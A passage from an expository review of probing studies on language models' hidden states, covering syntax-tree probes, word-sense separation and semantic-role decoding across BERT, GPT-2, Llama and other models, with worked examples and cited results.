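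The points in the worked example already have this property. The step from "chase" to its subject runs along the first axis, the step to its object along the second, and the step from "bats" to its modifier along the third. If the axes keep these meanings in every sentence, then in "The climber chases the bats", "climber" is at (1, 0, 0) and "bats" is at (0, 1, 0), so the two sentences can now be told apart.

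However, no layout can satisfy both objectives perfectly. The first two occurrences of "the" in the bat sentence are three links apart, by way of "bats" and "cave". If each article is one unit from its noun in the same direction, the articles are as far apart as the nouns, so their squared distance is 1 instead of 3. The trained probe is therefore a compromise, but on Meta's Llama 2, the Polar Probe still recovered about as many undirected links as the structural probe.

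Diego-Simón and colleagues tested the probe on the English Web Treebank, a hand-annotated collection of emails, blogs, reviews and similar texts. At layer 16, the probe identified the right words, direction and type for 70.2% of links using the larger BERT, 62.9% using Llama 2 and 60.6% using Mistral 7B, another decoder. Across the layers of Llama 2, it did roughly 90% better than the structural probe on this measure.

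They also measured how often two links of the same type were more nearly parallel than two links of different types, for which chance is 50%. The Polar Probe reached 95%. It reached 50% on a randomly initialised model, so the probe alone could not produce the directions. But the raw hidden states, without a probe, already gave 80%. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that words with the same part of speech cluster together, which partly reveals the type of link. For instance, identifying a link between an article and a noun takes little syntactic analysis. Subject and object links are a better test because both usually join a noun to a verb. In a plot of the test data, these links pointed in clearly different directions, though English word order also helps to distinguish them, since subjects mostly come before the verb and objects after it.

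### Nonsense words

In ordinary text, the meanings of words give clues to syntax. A reader who saw only the words "bats", "cave", "chase" and "climber" could guess that bats do the chasing. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, therefore tested probes on sentences in the style of Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". They replaced many of the words in the English Web Treebank's test sentences with invented ones that look like English and have the right endings, such as a plural "-s", and kept the syntactic trees the same. If a probe trained on normal text relied only on syntax, its score should not have changed.

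The scores fell for all three models tested, the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, by an amount that depended on the probe. One probe, the perceptron probe, is a simple parser that learns distances whose spanning tree matches the annotated one. Its share of correct links fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points, though with BERT it still scored 20.4 points above a baseline that used only static word vectors and positions.

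Hall Maudslay and Cotterell scored the structural probe by the correlation between predicted and true tree distances. Their baseline ignored the words and always gave the most typical tree for a sentence of that length. When they tested the probe on grammatical nonsense instead of normal sentences, BERT's lead over this baseline shrank from 0.078 to 0.037 (53%), and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. On the nonsense sentences, GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 obtained by linking each word to the next.

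The fall in performance shows that the probes had relied on meaning, but it does not show that the models lack syntax. Training on normal sentences does not stop a probe from using clues from meaning, and Hall Maudslay and Cotterell had too few invented words to train a probe on nonsense sentences. They conclude that results from such probes should not count as evidence about syntax until someone separates syntax from meaning.

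They also object that a tree without link directions or types captures little of syntax. Five words can form only $5^3 = 125$ such trees, and some are far more common than others, so a probe can score well by learning which shapes are typical. With directions and 36 types of link, there are over a billion possible trees.

### Long and nested sentences

In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) kept real words and varied the structure instead. They trained structural and Polar Probes on normal text, using the larger BERT, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, and tested them on 80,000 generated sentences. Adverbs separated the subject from the verb without adding a competing noun, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves". At a distance of three words, the probes' accuracy on the link between subject and verb had already dropped by about 0.4 on a scale from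 0 to 1. The Polar Probe's accuracy declined more slowly than the structural probe's.

In natural text, the probes also became less accurate as the head of a link got further from the root. For words ten links down, the trained probes did little better than raw distances between hidden states. Sentences with nested clauses make it possible to separate the effect of depth from that of distance between words. In "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the innermost subject and verb, "fox" and "protects", are the deepest pair but are adjacent. The probes did better on inner pairs like this than on outer ones, so distance between words mattered more than depth.

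One of the test structures, in which a single prepositional phrase separates the subject from the verb, matches the bat sentence. In these cases the probe tended to link the verb to both nouns, and it then lost the link between the preposition and its own noun. In the bat sentence, this error would link "chase" to "cave" as well as to "bats", and leave "near" without a link to "cave". The worked example therefore shows the geometry the probe is trained to find, and real hidden states often depart from it in this construction. The error was less common with BERT, which reads in both directions.

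The interfering noun disrupted the probe more when it had the same number as the subject. "The bats near the caves chase the climber" should therefore be harder for the probe than the version with "cave", because "caves" would also fit the verb. People tend to make agreement errors in the opposite case, when the nouns differ in number. Diego-Simón and colleagues see some similarity to human errors, for instance that a wrong verb form worsens the interference, but they call the similarity superficial.

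Surprisal, a measure of how unexpected a word is given the model's predictions, made almost no difference. Diego-Simón and colleagues take this to suggest that the probes should cope well with nonsensical sentences, which seems to conflict with the results on nonsense words. The reason may be that an unexpected real word still has a meaning and part of speech that the model learned in training, while an invented word offers little besides its ending and its place in the sentence.

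Despite these failures, the probes were far more accurate than a baseline based on word order. The failures may come from the probe's bias towards short links, which arises because most links in the training data join adjacent words. The model might also encode syntax in a form that no linear map can read, or it might itself parse the sentence incorrectly.

### Some links are easier than others

Scores differ widely between types of link, which an average over all links hides. Vigneaux and colleagues scored each type in the Penn Treebank separately. Fixed expressions and the auxiliary verbs of passive sentences scored near the top. The link between a main verb and the verb of an adverbial clause, as in "The cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven", scored near the bottom. Rarity doesn't explain the order, since adverbial clauses are about as common in the data as passive auxiliaries.

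Two factors explained most of the variation. One was the distance between the linked words in the sentence. The other was how varied the heads are, the head being the word on which the other depends. To measure variety, Vigneaux and colleagues used a version of entropy that takes similarity into account:

$$H = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 \sum_y Z_{xy}\,p(y).$$

Here $p(x)$ is the share of links of a given type that have the word $x$ as head, and $Z_{xy}$ is the similarity of words $x$ and $y$, from 0 to 1. $H$ is near zero when all the heads are close to synonyms and equals ordinary entropy when none are alike. With the distance measures held fixed, each extra bit of variety was associated with a score about 8 percentage points lower. Variety and the average and spread of the distances together accounted for 74% of the variation between link types in BERT, and the pattern was similar in the other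 four models.

A symbolic rule about grammatical objects would apply to "chase" and "consider" alike, however little the two verbs have in common. Vigneaux and colleagues found that links are harder to recover when they involve more diverse words, and conclude that the models' syntax is less abstract than such a rule. This evidence is indirect, because the probe uses one linear map for all these words, and the difficulty may come from the map rather than the models. The models' representations certainly depend on word order, since the results disappeared when the researchers repeated their analysis on a model trained on shuffled sentences.

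### Beyond the standard tree

If the probe only reproduced the tree it was trained on, two words that are always one link apart should always be about equally close. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, tested this in 13 decoders with 1 to 27 billion weights. Universal Dependencies is the annotation scheme of the English Web Treebank, on which they trained their structural probes. They then measured distances in sets of three questions:

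- What did she see him eat?
- What did she expect him to eat?
- What did she think he ate?

Linguists call the pattern wh-movement because "what" is the object of the last verb but comes at the front of the question. In the tree that Chen and Chin assume, the pronoun ("him" or "he") is one link from the last verb in all three questions. But at most layers in all 13 models, the probe put the two words further apart in the "expect" question than in the "see" question, and closer together in the "think" question. The differences were about 0.1 to 0.3, compared with typical distances of 2 to 3.

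Word order predicts only half of this pattern. The extra "to" could increase the distance between the words in the "expect" question, but the words are adjacent in both of the others. Chen and Chin explain the pattern with phase theory, a part of Noam Chomsky's Minimalist Program in which the grammar builds a sentence in stages, called phases, and closes off each one when it is complete. "He ate" is a full clause with its own tense, so both words belong to one completed phase. "Him to eat" has a phase boundary between the pronoun and the verb, but no larger phase containing both. On the traditional analysis, "him eat" has neither the boundary nor the larger phase. These differences would account for the observed distances if words in the same completed phase end up closer together. Chen and Chin acknowledge that this is an extra assumption, because phase theory is about how grammars build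 sentences and makes no predictions about vectors.

Agreement could also explain this result, since only "he ate" pairs a subject form with a tensed verb. To rule this out, Chen and Chin replaced the model's hidden state for the first verb in one question with the one from a matching question, without changing the words whose distance they measured. They predicted that replacing the state for "expect" with the one for "think", for example, would move the pronoun closer to the last verb and further from "what", and that the reverse swap would do the opposite. All of these changes appeared in 8 of the 13 models. In some of the others, one of the distances changed in the opposite direction from the prediction.

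The probe may simply have learned the longer distance from its training data. Some analyses of English attach "him" to "expect" instead of "eat", which puts two links between the pronoun and the last verb. Using an automatic parser, Chen and Chin checked that the distance stayed constant in 98.8% of their items, but the probe learned from human annotations, and the annotators may often have attached such pronouns to the first verb. The swap would not rule this out, because changing the first verb also changes which analysis fits.

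Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, asked whether hidden states distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, rather than whether they encode trees. A model's probabilities are a poor guide to grammaticality because they also reflect how likely people are to say a sentence. People often make agreement errors like "The key to the cabinets are on the table", and many grammatical sentences are so unusual that nobody has ever said them.

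Wang and colleagues took 50,000 sentences and damaged a copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling a few words. They then trained a linear probe to tell the originals from the damaged copies using the hidden state of the last token. English test sets built by linguists contain much subtler errors, but the probe still separated good sentences from bad ones better than the probabilities assigned by the Llama, Gemma and OLMo models in the study. It mostly did so in six other languages, without further training. With Gemma 2 9B, for example, the probe scored a randomly chosen good Swedish sentence above a randomly chosen bad one 83% of the time, compared with 66% for probabilities.

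The probe did worse than probabilities at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones when both were grammatical. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell had asked for this kind of separation between syntax and meaning, although a purely syntactic probe would have scored at chance, not just worse than probabilities. The probe also worked well with only about ten selected units, and even random sets of units carried some of the signal, as one would expect of a distributed representation. These results don't require the model to represent a tree, since it could register that a sentence is malformed without representing which word depends on which.

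### A tree, or distances?

Hewitt and Manning concluded that entire syntax trees are "embedded implicitly" in the geometry of the vectors. The evidence is that the links in the predicted trees agree with those of human annotators, and that words further apart in the annotated tree are also further apart in the mapped space. For the larger BERT at layer 16, the correlation between predicted and true distances was 0.87, compared with 0.73 for the untrained network. The tree shape of the output is not evidence of a tree in the model, because the last step of the method produces a tree from any set of distances, including random ones.

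Even so, the tree a probe recovers depends a good deal on which annotation scheme the analyst chooses for the training data. The annotation that Hewitt and Manning used attaches "cave" to "near" and "near" to "bats", which puts "cave" three links from "chase". Universal Dependencies attaches "cave" directly to "bats", so the distance is two. Researchers have trained successful probes for both schemes on the same layer of the larger BERT, so the hidden states seem to contain something that both trees approximate.

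The geometry is also partly the researcher's choice. *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces* (2021) maps BERT's vectors into a curved space, which has more room for branches to spread out, and reports that distances there match the trees better than those in flat space. Coenen and colleagues recovered links from attention weights instead of distances between hidden states. For each pair of words, they collected the weights assigned by all 144 attention heads of the smaller BERT. A linear classifier used these weights to detect whether a link existed with 85.8% accuracy, on data where half the pairs were linked, and to identify the type of an existing link with 71.9% accuracy.

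The evidence best supports the view that trained models hold graded information about which words belong together, from which an analyst can rebuild most of the tree of an ordinary sentence. In a symbolic tree, the link between "bats" and "chase" is either present or absent, however far apart the words are. The links encoded by distances in hidden states are weaker when the words are far apart, and they vary with the type of link and the words involved. The model may still use these distances, but a high probe score cannot establish that. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) found that, across 32 models, probe scores did not predict how reliably a model preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones.

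## Word senses in hidden states

Word senses are a good test of whether hidden states reflect context, because the word alone does not determine its sense. Marques, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* that every occurrence of "bat" starts out as the same vector, so any difference by sense in its later hidden states must come from the surrounding words. A static vector for "bat" blends the two senses, weighted by how often each occurs in the training text.

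### Averaging the occurrences of a sense

The simplest sense probe only requires taking averages. For each sense $s$ of a word, the researcher collects the hidden states of the $n_s$ occurrences that annotators labelled with that sense and computes their average, or centroid:

$$c_s = \frac{1}{n_s}\sum_{i=1}^{n_s} h_i.$$

A new occurrence of a word gets the sense whose centroid is closest to its hidden state. As an invented example, suppose each hidden state had only two numbers and annotators had labelled six occurrences of "bat".

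| Sense | Hidden states | Centroid |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | (5, 1), (4, 3), (3, 2) | (4, 2) |
| Baseball | (0, 3), (1, 5), (2, 4) | (1, 4) |

In "A bat flew out of the attic", the hidden state for "bat" might be (3, 1). Its squared distance is 2 from the animal centroid and 13 from the baseball centroid, so the probe labels it as the animal. "There was a bat in the garage" gives little evidence of which sense is meant, and the hidden state for "bat" might be (2.4, 3). The squared distances are then 3.56 and 2.96, so the probe labels it as baseball by a small margin.

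With two senses, choosing the nearest centroid is equivalent to using a linear probe. A hidden state $(x, y)$ is closer to the animal centroid exactly when $3x - 2y > 1.5$, which compares a weighted sum with a threshold. The weights come from two averages and aren't optimised to fit the labels, so the probe has little room to memorise. It can fail when occurrences of one sense form separate clusters, because their average may fall in the empty space between the clusters.

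Nearest-neighbour probes avoid this problem by comparing a new occurrence of a word with individual labelled occurrences and choosing the sense that appears most often among the closest few. *Does BERT Make Any Sense?* (2019) used this method and, according to *BERT Has Uncommon Sense* (2021), set new records on two standard test sets.

### BERT in 2019

Coenen and colleagues took their centroids from SemCor, a collection of English texts in which annotators labelled words with senses from the dictionary database WordNet. On separate test texts, the centroids from the smaller BERT's final layer gave the right sense 71.1% of the time, slightly better than any earlier system. The same method with ELMo scored 70.1%, and always choosing a word's most frequent sense scored 64.8%. Accuracy rose with every layer of BERT.

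Coenen and colleagues next trained a matrix to bring occurrences of the same sense together and move different senses apart, much as the structural probe does for syntax. Reducing the vectors from 768 dimensions to 128 did not lower accuracy (71.2%), and they suggested that sense information may lie in a smaller subspace. But a random matrix of the same size still scored 69.6%, so almost any 128 directions carry most of this information. At 16 dimensions, the trained matrix scored four points higher than the random one but barely better than choosing the most frequent sense.

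They also tested whether a misleading context would move a word's vector. They took 25,096 pairs of sentences that used the same word in different senses, such as "went to London" and "went prone on his stomach", and joined each pair with "and". In the final layer, the word's vector was closer to the wrong sense's centroid in 2.43% of the separate sentences and 8.23% of the joined ones. Adding a random sentence had no such effect. BERT's attention had apparently mixed in meaning from the other half of the joined sentence, which a reader would have ignored.

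### Senses in left-to-right models

Decoders such as Llama can't use later words to determine a word's sense. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, using probes that predicted a property of one word, such as whether the object of a sentence is alive, from the hidden state of another. The probes did well from every position in BERT, but very poorly in Llama when the hidden state came from a word before the one whose property they were predicting.

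This may be why some small encoders separate senses better than much larger decoders. In *Exploring Layer-wise Representations of English and Chinese Homonymy in Pre-trained Language Models*, Ma, Xie and colleagues (2025) compared 21 models on homonyms, words with unrelated meanings such as "bank". Their score is the average similarity between occurrences with the same meaning, minus the average for occurrences with different meanings. They measured similarity in degrees of angle and corrected it for how similar random words are in the same layer. In English, the smaller BERT model scored 18.5 degrees, while Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 70 times as many weights, scored 16.9. However, two RoBERTa models, also encoders, scored only 11.4 and 13.0.

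In the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, separation peaked in the early or middle layers and then fell, while in the GPT-2 family it peaked late.

A fall in separation could mean that a model loses the distinction between senses. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, investigated this in August 2026 by tracking predictions as well as hidden states. They used three decoders and, for each, about 160 pairs of sentences containing a homonym and 90 containing a word with related meanings, such as "mouse" for the animal and the computer device. At every layer, they measured the cosine distance between the word's two hidden states,

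$$d = 1 - \frac{h_A \cdot h_B}{\lVert h_A\rVert\,\lVert h_B\rVert},$$

which is 0 when the vectors point in the same direction and 1 when they are perpendicular. They also applied the model's output step to each hidden state, as if that layer were the last, to get a probability for every possible next token. The difference between the resulting distributions $P$ and $Q$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

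$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{Q_i}.$$

The table gives the results for homonyms in early, middle and late layers. For Llama and Qwen, some divergences were infinite, so Scott and colleagues ranked them on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Cosine distance | Divergence of predictions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (12 layers) | 0.069, 0.215, 0.167 | 2.08, 10.70, 16.45 |
| Llama 3.2 3B (28 layers) | 0.48, 0.55, 0.48 | 0.14, 0.46, 0.82 (ranks) |
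| Qwen2.5 32B (64 layers) | 0.38, 0.63, 0.42 | 0.14, 0.53, 0.89 (ranks) |

In all three models, the hidden states moved apart and then partly came back together, while the predictions kept diverging. In Qwen's final layer, however, the distance between hidden states rose steeply again.

Scott and colleagues then replaced the word's hidden state in one sentence with its hidden state from the other. When they did this in late layers, about 95% of the model's ten most likely next tokens matched those for the sentence the state came from, so the late states still carried the difference. This match is nearly automatic in the last few layers, because a decoder predicts the next token from the current token's hidden state. Besides the sense, the swap transfers everything else the state contains about the sentence.

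The choice of sentences weakens the result somewhat. Scott and colleagues kept only pairs for which the model's predictions already differed, which partly guarantees a large divergence at the end. Some pairs put the clue after the word, as in "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs". In a decoder, the two hidden states for "pen" are then identical at every layer. The pairs for "bat" failed the checks for every model.

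Scott and colleagues acknowledge that they did not train a probe, so they can't say whether the senses are linearly decodable in late layers. Feng and colleagues trained probes on the final layer of two Llama models to decide whether a word had the same sense in two sentences. The probes did about as well with only the cosine similarity between the word's two vectors as with the full vectors, so the full vectors added little, at least on that task.

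### Similar vectors, different meanings

Two hidden states can be nearly parallel and still lead to opposite predictions. Suppose the two senses of "bat" have the hidden states (1, 1) and (1, −1) in a middle layer. These are perpendicular, so their cosine distance is 1. Later layers add 9 to the first number of each, giving (10, 1) and (10, −1). The cosine distance drops to 0.02, although the difference between the vectors is unchanged. If the log-odds of "flew" over "broke" as the next word equal five times the second number, then "flew" gets 99.3% of the probability shared by the two words for the first sense and 0.7% for the second. A linear probe would also separate the two senses perfectly.

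Real hidden states often have a large shared component like this, so even unrelated words point in similar directions. This is called anisotropy, and Scott and colleagues did not correct for it. They argue that it can't explain their result because earlier work found that anisotropy in decoders is greatest in the middle layers, where the senses were furthest apart. But in the Llama models that Feng and colleagues measured, random words became more similar towards the last layers, which would by itself make two senses look closer. Ma and colleagues did correct for anisotropy, so their results are better evidence that the late fall is real in Llama and Qwen.

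Word vectors can also be highly similar for reasons other than meaning. Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, describe a test in which Garcia replaced "coach" in "we're going to the airport by coach" with "bus" or "bicycle". BERT's vector for "coach" should have been closer to "bus", but the synonym was closer in fewer than half of such cases. Garcia attributed this to BERT's heavy reliance on the surrounding words, which are identical in all three sentences. Scott and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* that shared vocabulary can also distort similarity scores. This matters for search engines that rank documents by cosine similarity, although they didn't test one.

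### Are senses discrete?

A centroid probe takes the list of senses as given. WordNet's list is long, and people often disagree about which entry applies. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) asked three professional lexicographers to independently label 363 words in context. All three chose the same WordNet sense only 35.5% of the time. The researchers had selected these difficult cases because language models disputed the existing labels. On the full test set of 4,861 words, the best model chose the accepted sense from WordNet's list 95.6% of the time.

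Many disagreements were about very fine distinctions. In a sentence about a court ruling that there was "no evidence" of a biased jury, two lexicographers chose the everyday sense of "evidence" and one chose the legal sense. When Philippov and colleagues merged closely related senses, three-way agreement rose to 63.1%. Merging senses always raises agreement somewhat, so they compared their merger with 1,000 random mergers of the same size. Their merger raised a chance-corrected measure of agreement by 0.203, compared with an average of 0.093 for the random ones.

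Some distinctions between senses are much firmer than others. The two meanings of "bat", the animal and the club, are easy to tell apart, but the line between "evidence" in general and "evidence" in court is partly a product of how lexicographers divide senses. Philippov and colleagues cite earlier studies in which annotators could rate how well each sense applied instead of choosing one. The annotators gave graded ratings, and the uses of some words formed much clearer clusters than those of others.

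Hidden states show graded differences too. When Coenen and colleagues plotted BERT's vectors for "die" in 1,000 Wikipedia sentences, the vectors formed separate clusters for three meanings. Within one cluster, they were arranged roughly by how many people had died. Feng and colleagues trained probes to predict ratings, such as how concrete a word is in its sentence, instead of labels. The predictions from Llama correlated strongly with people's average ratings. In *Evaluating Contextualized Representations of (Spanish) Ambiguous Words*, Riviere, Beatty-Martínez and Trott asked people to rate how related a noun's meanings were in two sentences. Distances between vectors from BERT-type models accounted for some of the variation in these ratings, but less than other people's ratings did.

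Clustering hidden states without labels does not recover dictionary senses. Marques and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which no unsupervised clustering method did better than treating every word as having only one sense. The problem could lie in the hidden states, the clustering methods or the dictionary.

### When annotators disagree

Disputed labels affect a sense probe in both training and scoring. Philippov and colleagues had two language models relabel SemCor, the source of Coenen and colleagues' centroids, and each model disagreed with about 21% of the original labels. Not all of the disputed labels were wrong, but three older disambiguation systems improved by 2.4 to 3.4 points on the original human-labelled test set after retraining on one model's labels, so many of that model's changes were probably corrections.

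Suppose a fifth of the occurrences labelled as animals in the worked example were really baseball bats. The animal centroid would move from (4, 2) to about (3.4, 2.4), and the bat in the garage would be classified as an animal. The effect in SemCor is probably smaller, because disputed labels often involve senses that are close together.

An apparent error by the probe may be an error in the label. The test set labelled "study" in "The study focuses on a microbe found on Earth" as the activity of investigating, but all three lexicographers chose the "written report" sense because the next sentence mentions "the report". A probe that correctly chose that sense would have been marked wrong. However, a model that saw only the first sentence would have lacked the evidence for that choice.

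When annotators are split, choosing the minority's sense is weak evidence that a model lacks the distinction. Pairs of the lexicographers agreed on only 47% to 59% of the difficult cases, so a probe that matched one of them 55% of the time would be within the human range. *Does BERT Make Any Sense?* gives examples of such near misses, including confusion between two senses of "watch", looking attentively and following with the eyes. An error matters more when annotators agree and the senses are very different, as when a model mistakes an animal for a piece of sports equipment.

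A fairer score would compare the probe's probabilities with the spread of human answers. If two annotators choose sense A and one chooses sense B, and the probe gives A the probability $p$, its average loss in bits is

$$-\tfrac{2}{3}\log_2 p - \tfrac{1}{3}\log_2(1-p).$$

The loss is lowest, at 0.92 bits, when $p$ is two thirds. It is 2.22 bits for a probe that is 99% sure of the majority sense, although both probes would have the same ordinary accuracy. Philippov and colleagues published each lexicographer's individual choices, so researchers can score probes this way.

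## Semantic roles: who did what to whom

A semantic role relates a participant to an event, unlike a word sense, which belongs to one word. Comparing an active sentence with its passive, and with a version that swaps its subject and object, shows how semantic roles differ from such grammatical functions.

| Sentence | Subject | Agent | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bats chase the climber. | bats | bats | climber |
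| The climber is chased by the bats. | climber | bats | climber |
| The climber chases the bats. | climber | climber | bats |

The passive describes the same event as the first sentence with a different subject. The reversal keeps the first sentence's grammatical structure but swaps who acts on whom. A probe that detected only subjects would identify the wrong agent in the passive and the right one in the other two sentences, so it could score well on mostly active text without any information about roles.

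### Edge probing

*What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) introduced edge probing, a method for decoding relations between spans of a sentence, where a span is a word or several neighbouring words. For "Mary pushed John", the researcher supplies the spans "pushed" and "Mary", and the probe has to label Mary as the pusher. The probe receives only the vectors of the words inside the two spans, so any information it uses from the rest of the sentence must already be in those vectors.

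The probe first reduces each span to one vector $v$, then joins the two vectors and passes them through a small two-layer network (MLP):

$$v = \sum_{i \in \text{span}} a_i\,P h_i, \qquad p = \sigma\big(\mathrm{MLP}([v_1; v_2])\big).$$

$h_i$ is the vector of word $i$, $P$ is a trained matrix, and the trained weights $a_i$ determine how much each word contributes. The function $\sigma$ gives each label its own probability, so a participant can have several labels at once. For BERT, each $h_i$ was a trained mixture of all the layers. Tenney and others later used such mixtures to estimate the order in which properties appear across the layers.

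The role labels came from OntoNotes, a large annotated collection of English. Core roles are the main participants, such as the pusher and the person pushed, while non-core roles include purpose and cause. Tenney and colleagues also probed for "proto-role" properties, which derive from the linguist David Dowty's 1991 argument that agents and patients are not sharp categories. A typical agent acts deliberately and is sentient, a typical patient changes state, and a participant can be more or less typical. In "The boy threw a rock", an example from *On the Role of Semantic Proto-roles in Semantic Analysis* (Spaulding, Ahmed and Martin, 2025), the boy has volition and the rock changes location. Annotators rated from 1 to 5 how likely each property was to hold. Probing studies turn ratings of 4 and 5 into "yes" and the rest into "no", which removes most of the gradation.

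The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of correct labels the probe finds. The context-free vectors are the ones BERT looks up before its first layer.

| Property | Context-free vectors | Larger BERT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All semantic roles | 76.5 | 92.3 | 15.8 |
| Core roles | 76.3 | 94.6 | 18.3 |
| Non-core roles | 76.9 | 86.9 | 10.0 |
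| Proto-role properties, first dataset | 79.6 | 85.8 | 6.2 |
| Proto-role properties, second dataset | 81.6 | 84.1 | 2.5 |

Context removed about three quarters of the shortfall for core roles, but only about a seventh for the second set of proto-role properties. Tenney and colleagues point out that core roles are closely tied to syntax, and conclude that these models encode syntax better than higher-level meaning. The proto-role scores are harder to interpret because the noun alone determines many of the properties and the labels are noisy. A boy, for example, is sentient in almost any sentence. A single annotator labelled the first dataset, and the usual scoring counts "not applicable" as "no". When Spaulding and colleagues asked GPT-4o about the properties directly, they found that this convention alone lowered its score on that dataset from 81.1 to 61.3, though a trained probe can learn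 the convention.

Much of the context that helps with core roles is close by. When Tenney and colleagues gave context-free vectors a window of two words on either side, the probe reached 80 to 90% of ELMo's performance on core roles. The window often includes a word that signals the role, like "by". A version of ELMo with random weights also beat the context-free vectors, but training accounted for over 70% of ELMo's improvement over them across all tasks.

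In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) made a similar comparison with four small decoders they trained on Wikipedia. Their probe had to mark the answer to a question such as "Who took a walk?" in the sentence "The dog took a long walk in the park". It scored 36 to 45 F1 on the trained decoders and 24 to 26 when the transformer layers had random weights. Training the whole model on the task raised the scores to between 45 and 66, so learning to predict the next word had provided roughly half of that improvement over random weights. However, the word "who" makes the task easier because it narrows the answer to people and animals.

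### When the words give the role away

As with syntax trees, probes for semantic roles may rely on clues from word meaning. In *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*, Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022) showed people a verb and two nouns from a real sentence, with the nouns in random order and grammatical endings removed. English speakers identified the agent correctly about 89% of the time and Russian speakers about 87%. A neural classifier on a similar task had a median accuracy of 87% across 30 languages. Mahowald and colleagues conclude that grammar is necessary for identifying the agent in at most 10 to 15% of such sentences, although it is crucial in cases like "Ray helped Lu".

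Edge probing's context-free baseline doesn't rule out this kind of guessing, because it has the verb and only one noun, while Mahowald's participants had both nouns. In "The dog chewed the bone", BERT's vector for "dog" may also contain information about "bone", and a probe could use it to predict which noun is the more plausible agent. Tenney and colleagues tried adding an unordered record of the sentence's words to the baseline, and for most tasks this closed only a small part of the gap to the full model. That weakens the objection, but a simple record of words may not capture which combinations are plausible. For example, travellers are usually likelier agents than maps, but a map is more likely to baffle a traveller than the reverse.

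A more direct test uses sentences in which the nouns' meanings suggest the wrong grammatical roles. In *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022) trained probes on ordinary text to distinguish subjects from objects, then tested them on sentences with the nouns swapped, such as "The onion chopped the chef". In BERT's early layers, predictions depended mostly on the noun's meaning, but in later layers the probes classified both the normal and the swapped sentences with high accuracy. GPT-2 gave similar results. This change was not visible in average accuracy because most nouns in natural text are in their expected position. When Papadimitriou and colleagues moved words up to two places, accuracy on unexpected subjects and objects fell close to chance, so the approximate order of the nouns was not enough to classify them.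 However, these probes predicted grammatical function rather than semantic role, and the subject of a passive sentence is usually not the agent.

### Reversible sentences

In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) used reversible sentences, in which either participant could equally well be the agent, so that plausibility gave no clue to the roles. They wrote 94 base sentences, such as "The lawyer saved the author", and made four variants of each.

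| Variant | Roles | Syntax |
|---|---|---|
| The attorney rescued the writer. | same | same |
| The author was saved by the lawyer. | same | different |
| The author saved the lawyer. | reversed | same |
| The attorney was rescued by the writer. | reversed | different |

They ran the sentences through BERT, GPT-2 small, Llama 2 7B and Persimmon 8B, and took one vector per sentence. For BERT, this was the hidden state of the marker token at the start, and for the three decoders it was that of the final full stop, which can contain information from the whole sentence. They rescaled every unit so that a few very active ones could not dominate, then measured the cosine similarity between each variant and its base sentence.

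In all four models, the role reversal "The author saved the lawyer" was closer to the base sentence than the passive "The author was saved by the lawyer" was. The passive should have been closer if roles mattered more than syntax. Denning and colleagues estimate that the reversal would be closer in 95 to 100% of sentence sets for BERT and in 77 to 91% for Llama 2, the model with the weakest effect. The finding held across layers and when they averaged the vectors of all the tokens. Shared vocabulary also mattered, since both variants were closer to the base sentence than the one with synonyms, which kept its roles and syntax. This slightly complicates the main comparison, because the reversal has the same words as the base sentence, while the passive adds "was" and "by".

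About 120 people rated the similarity of such pairs on a scale from 1 to 100. Each person rated only one pair per variant, mixed with unrelated pairs to hide the purpose of the study. They rated the passive as much more similar to the base sentence than the reversal. The passive scored about as high as the synonym version, and the reversal scored about as low as the variant that changed both roles and syntax.

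Overall similarity could miss roles that only a few units encode, so in a second experiment Denning and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether two sentences had the same roles from the difference between their vectors. With simple actives and passives, a classifier could have succeeded by combining the order of the nouns with the presence of "by", so the researchers wrote 1,200 sentences in 12 structures, ranging from "The man gave the woman the milk" to "It was the woman who the milk was given to by the man". They trained each classifier on ten structures and tested it on the other two, covering all 66 ways to choose those two.

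Chance was 50%, and most layers scored below 60%. The best layer, the fifth in GPT-2, averaged between 59% and 67%. Its accuracy ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on the two structures tested, and was at or below chance for nearly 35% of the combinations. When sentences differed in one or two syntactic features, 70.3% of the human participants rated a pair with the same roles as more similar than a pair with opposite roles. This is only a rough benchmark, because nobody had asked them to identify roles.

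Attention heads gave a very different result. Denning and colleagues recorded how much weight each of BERT's 144 heads put on the links between the verb and the nouns, and trained the same kind of classifier on those weights. The best head, in layer 11, reached 79% accuracy. Its accuracy fell only slightly as the number of syntactic differences between the sentences increased, from 80.1% with none to 78.4% with three. In most structures, the verb gave more weight to the agent than to the patient, whether or not the agent was the subject. The 79% is somewhat inflated because it is the highest of 144 scores, but many other heads also exceeded chance after correction for the number of tests. Denning and colleagues did not test heads in the decoders, where a word cannot attend to later words.

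### Why the two results can both hold

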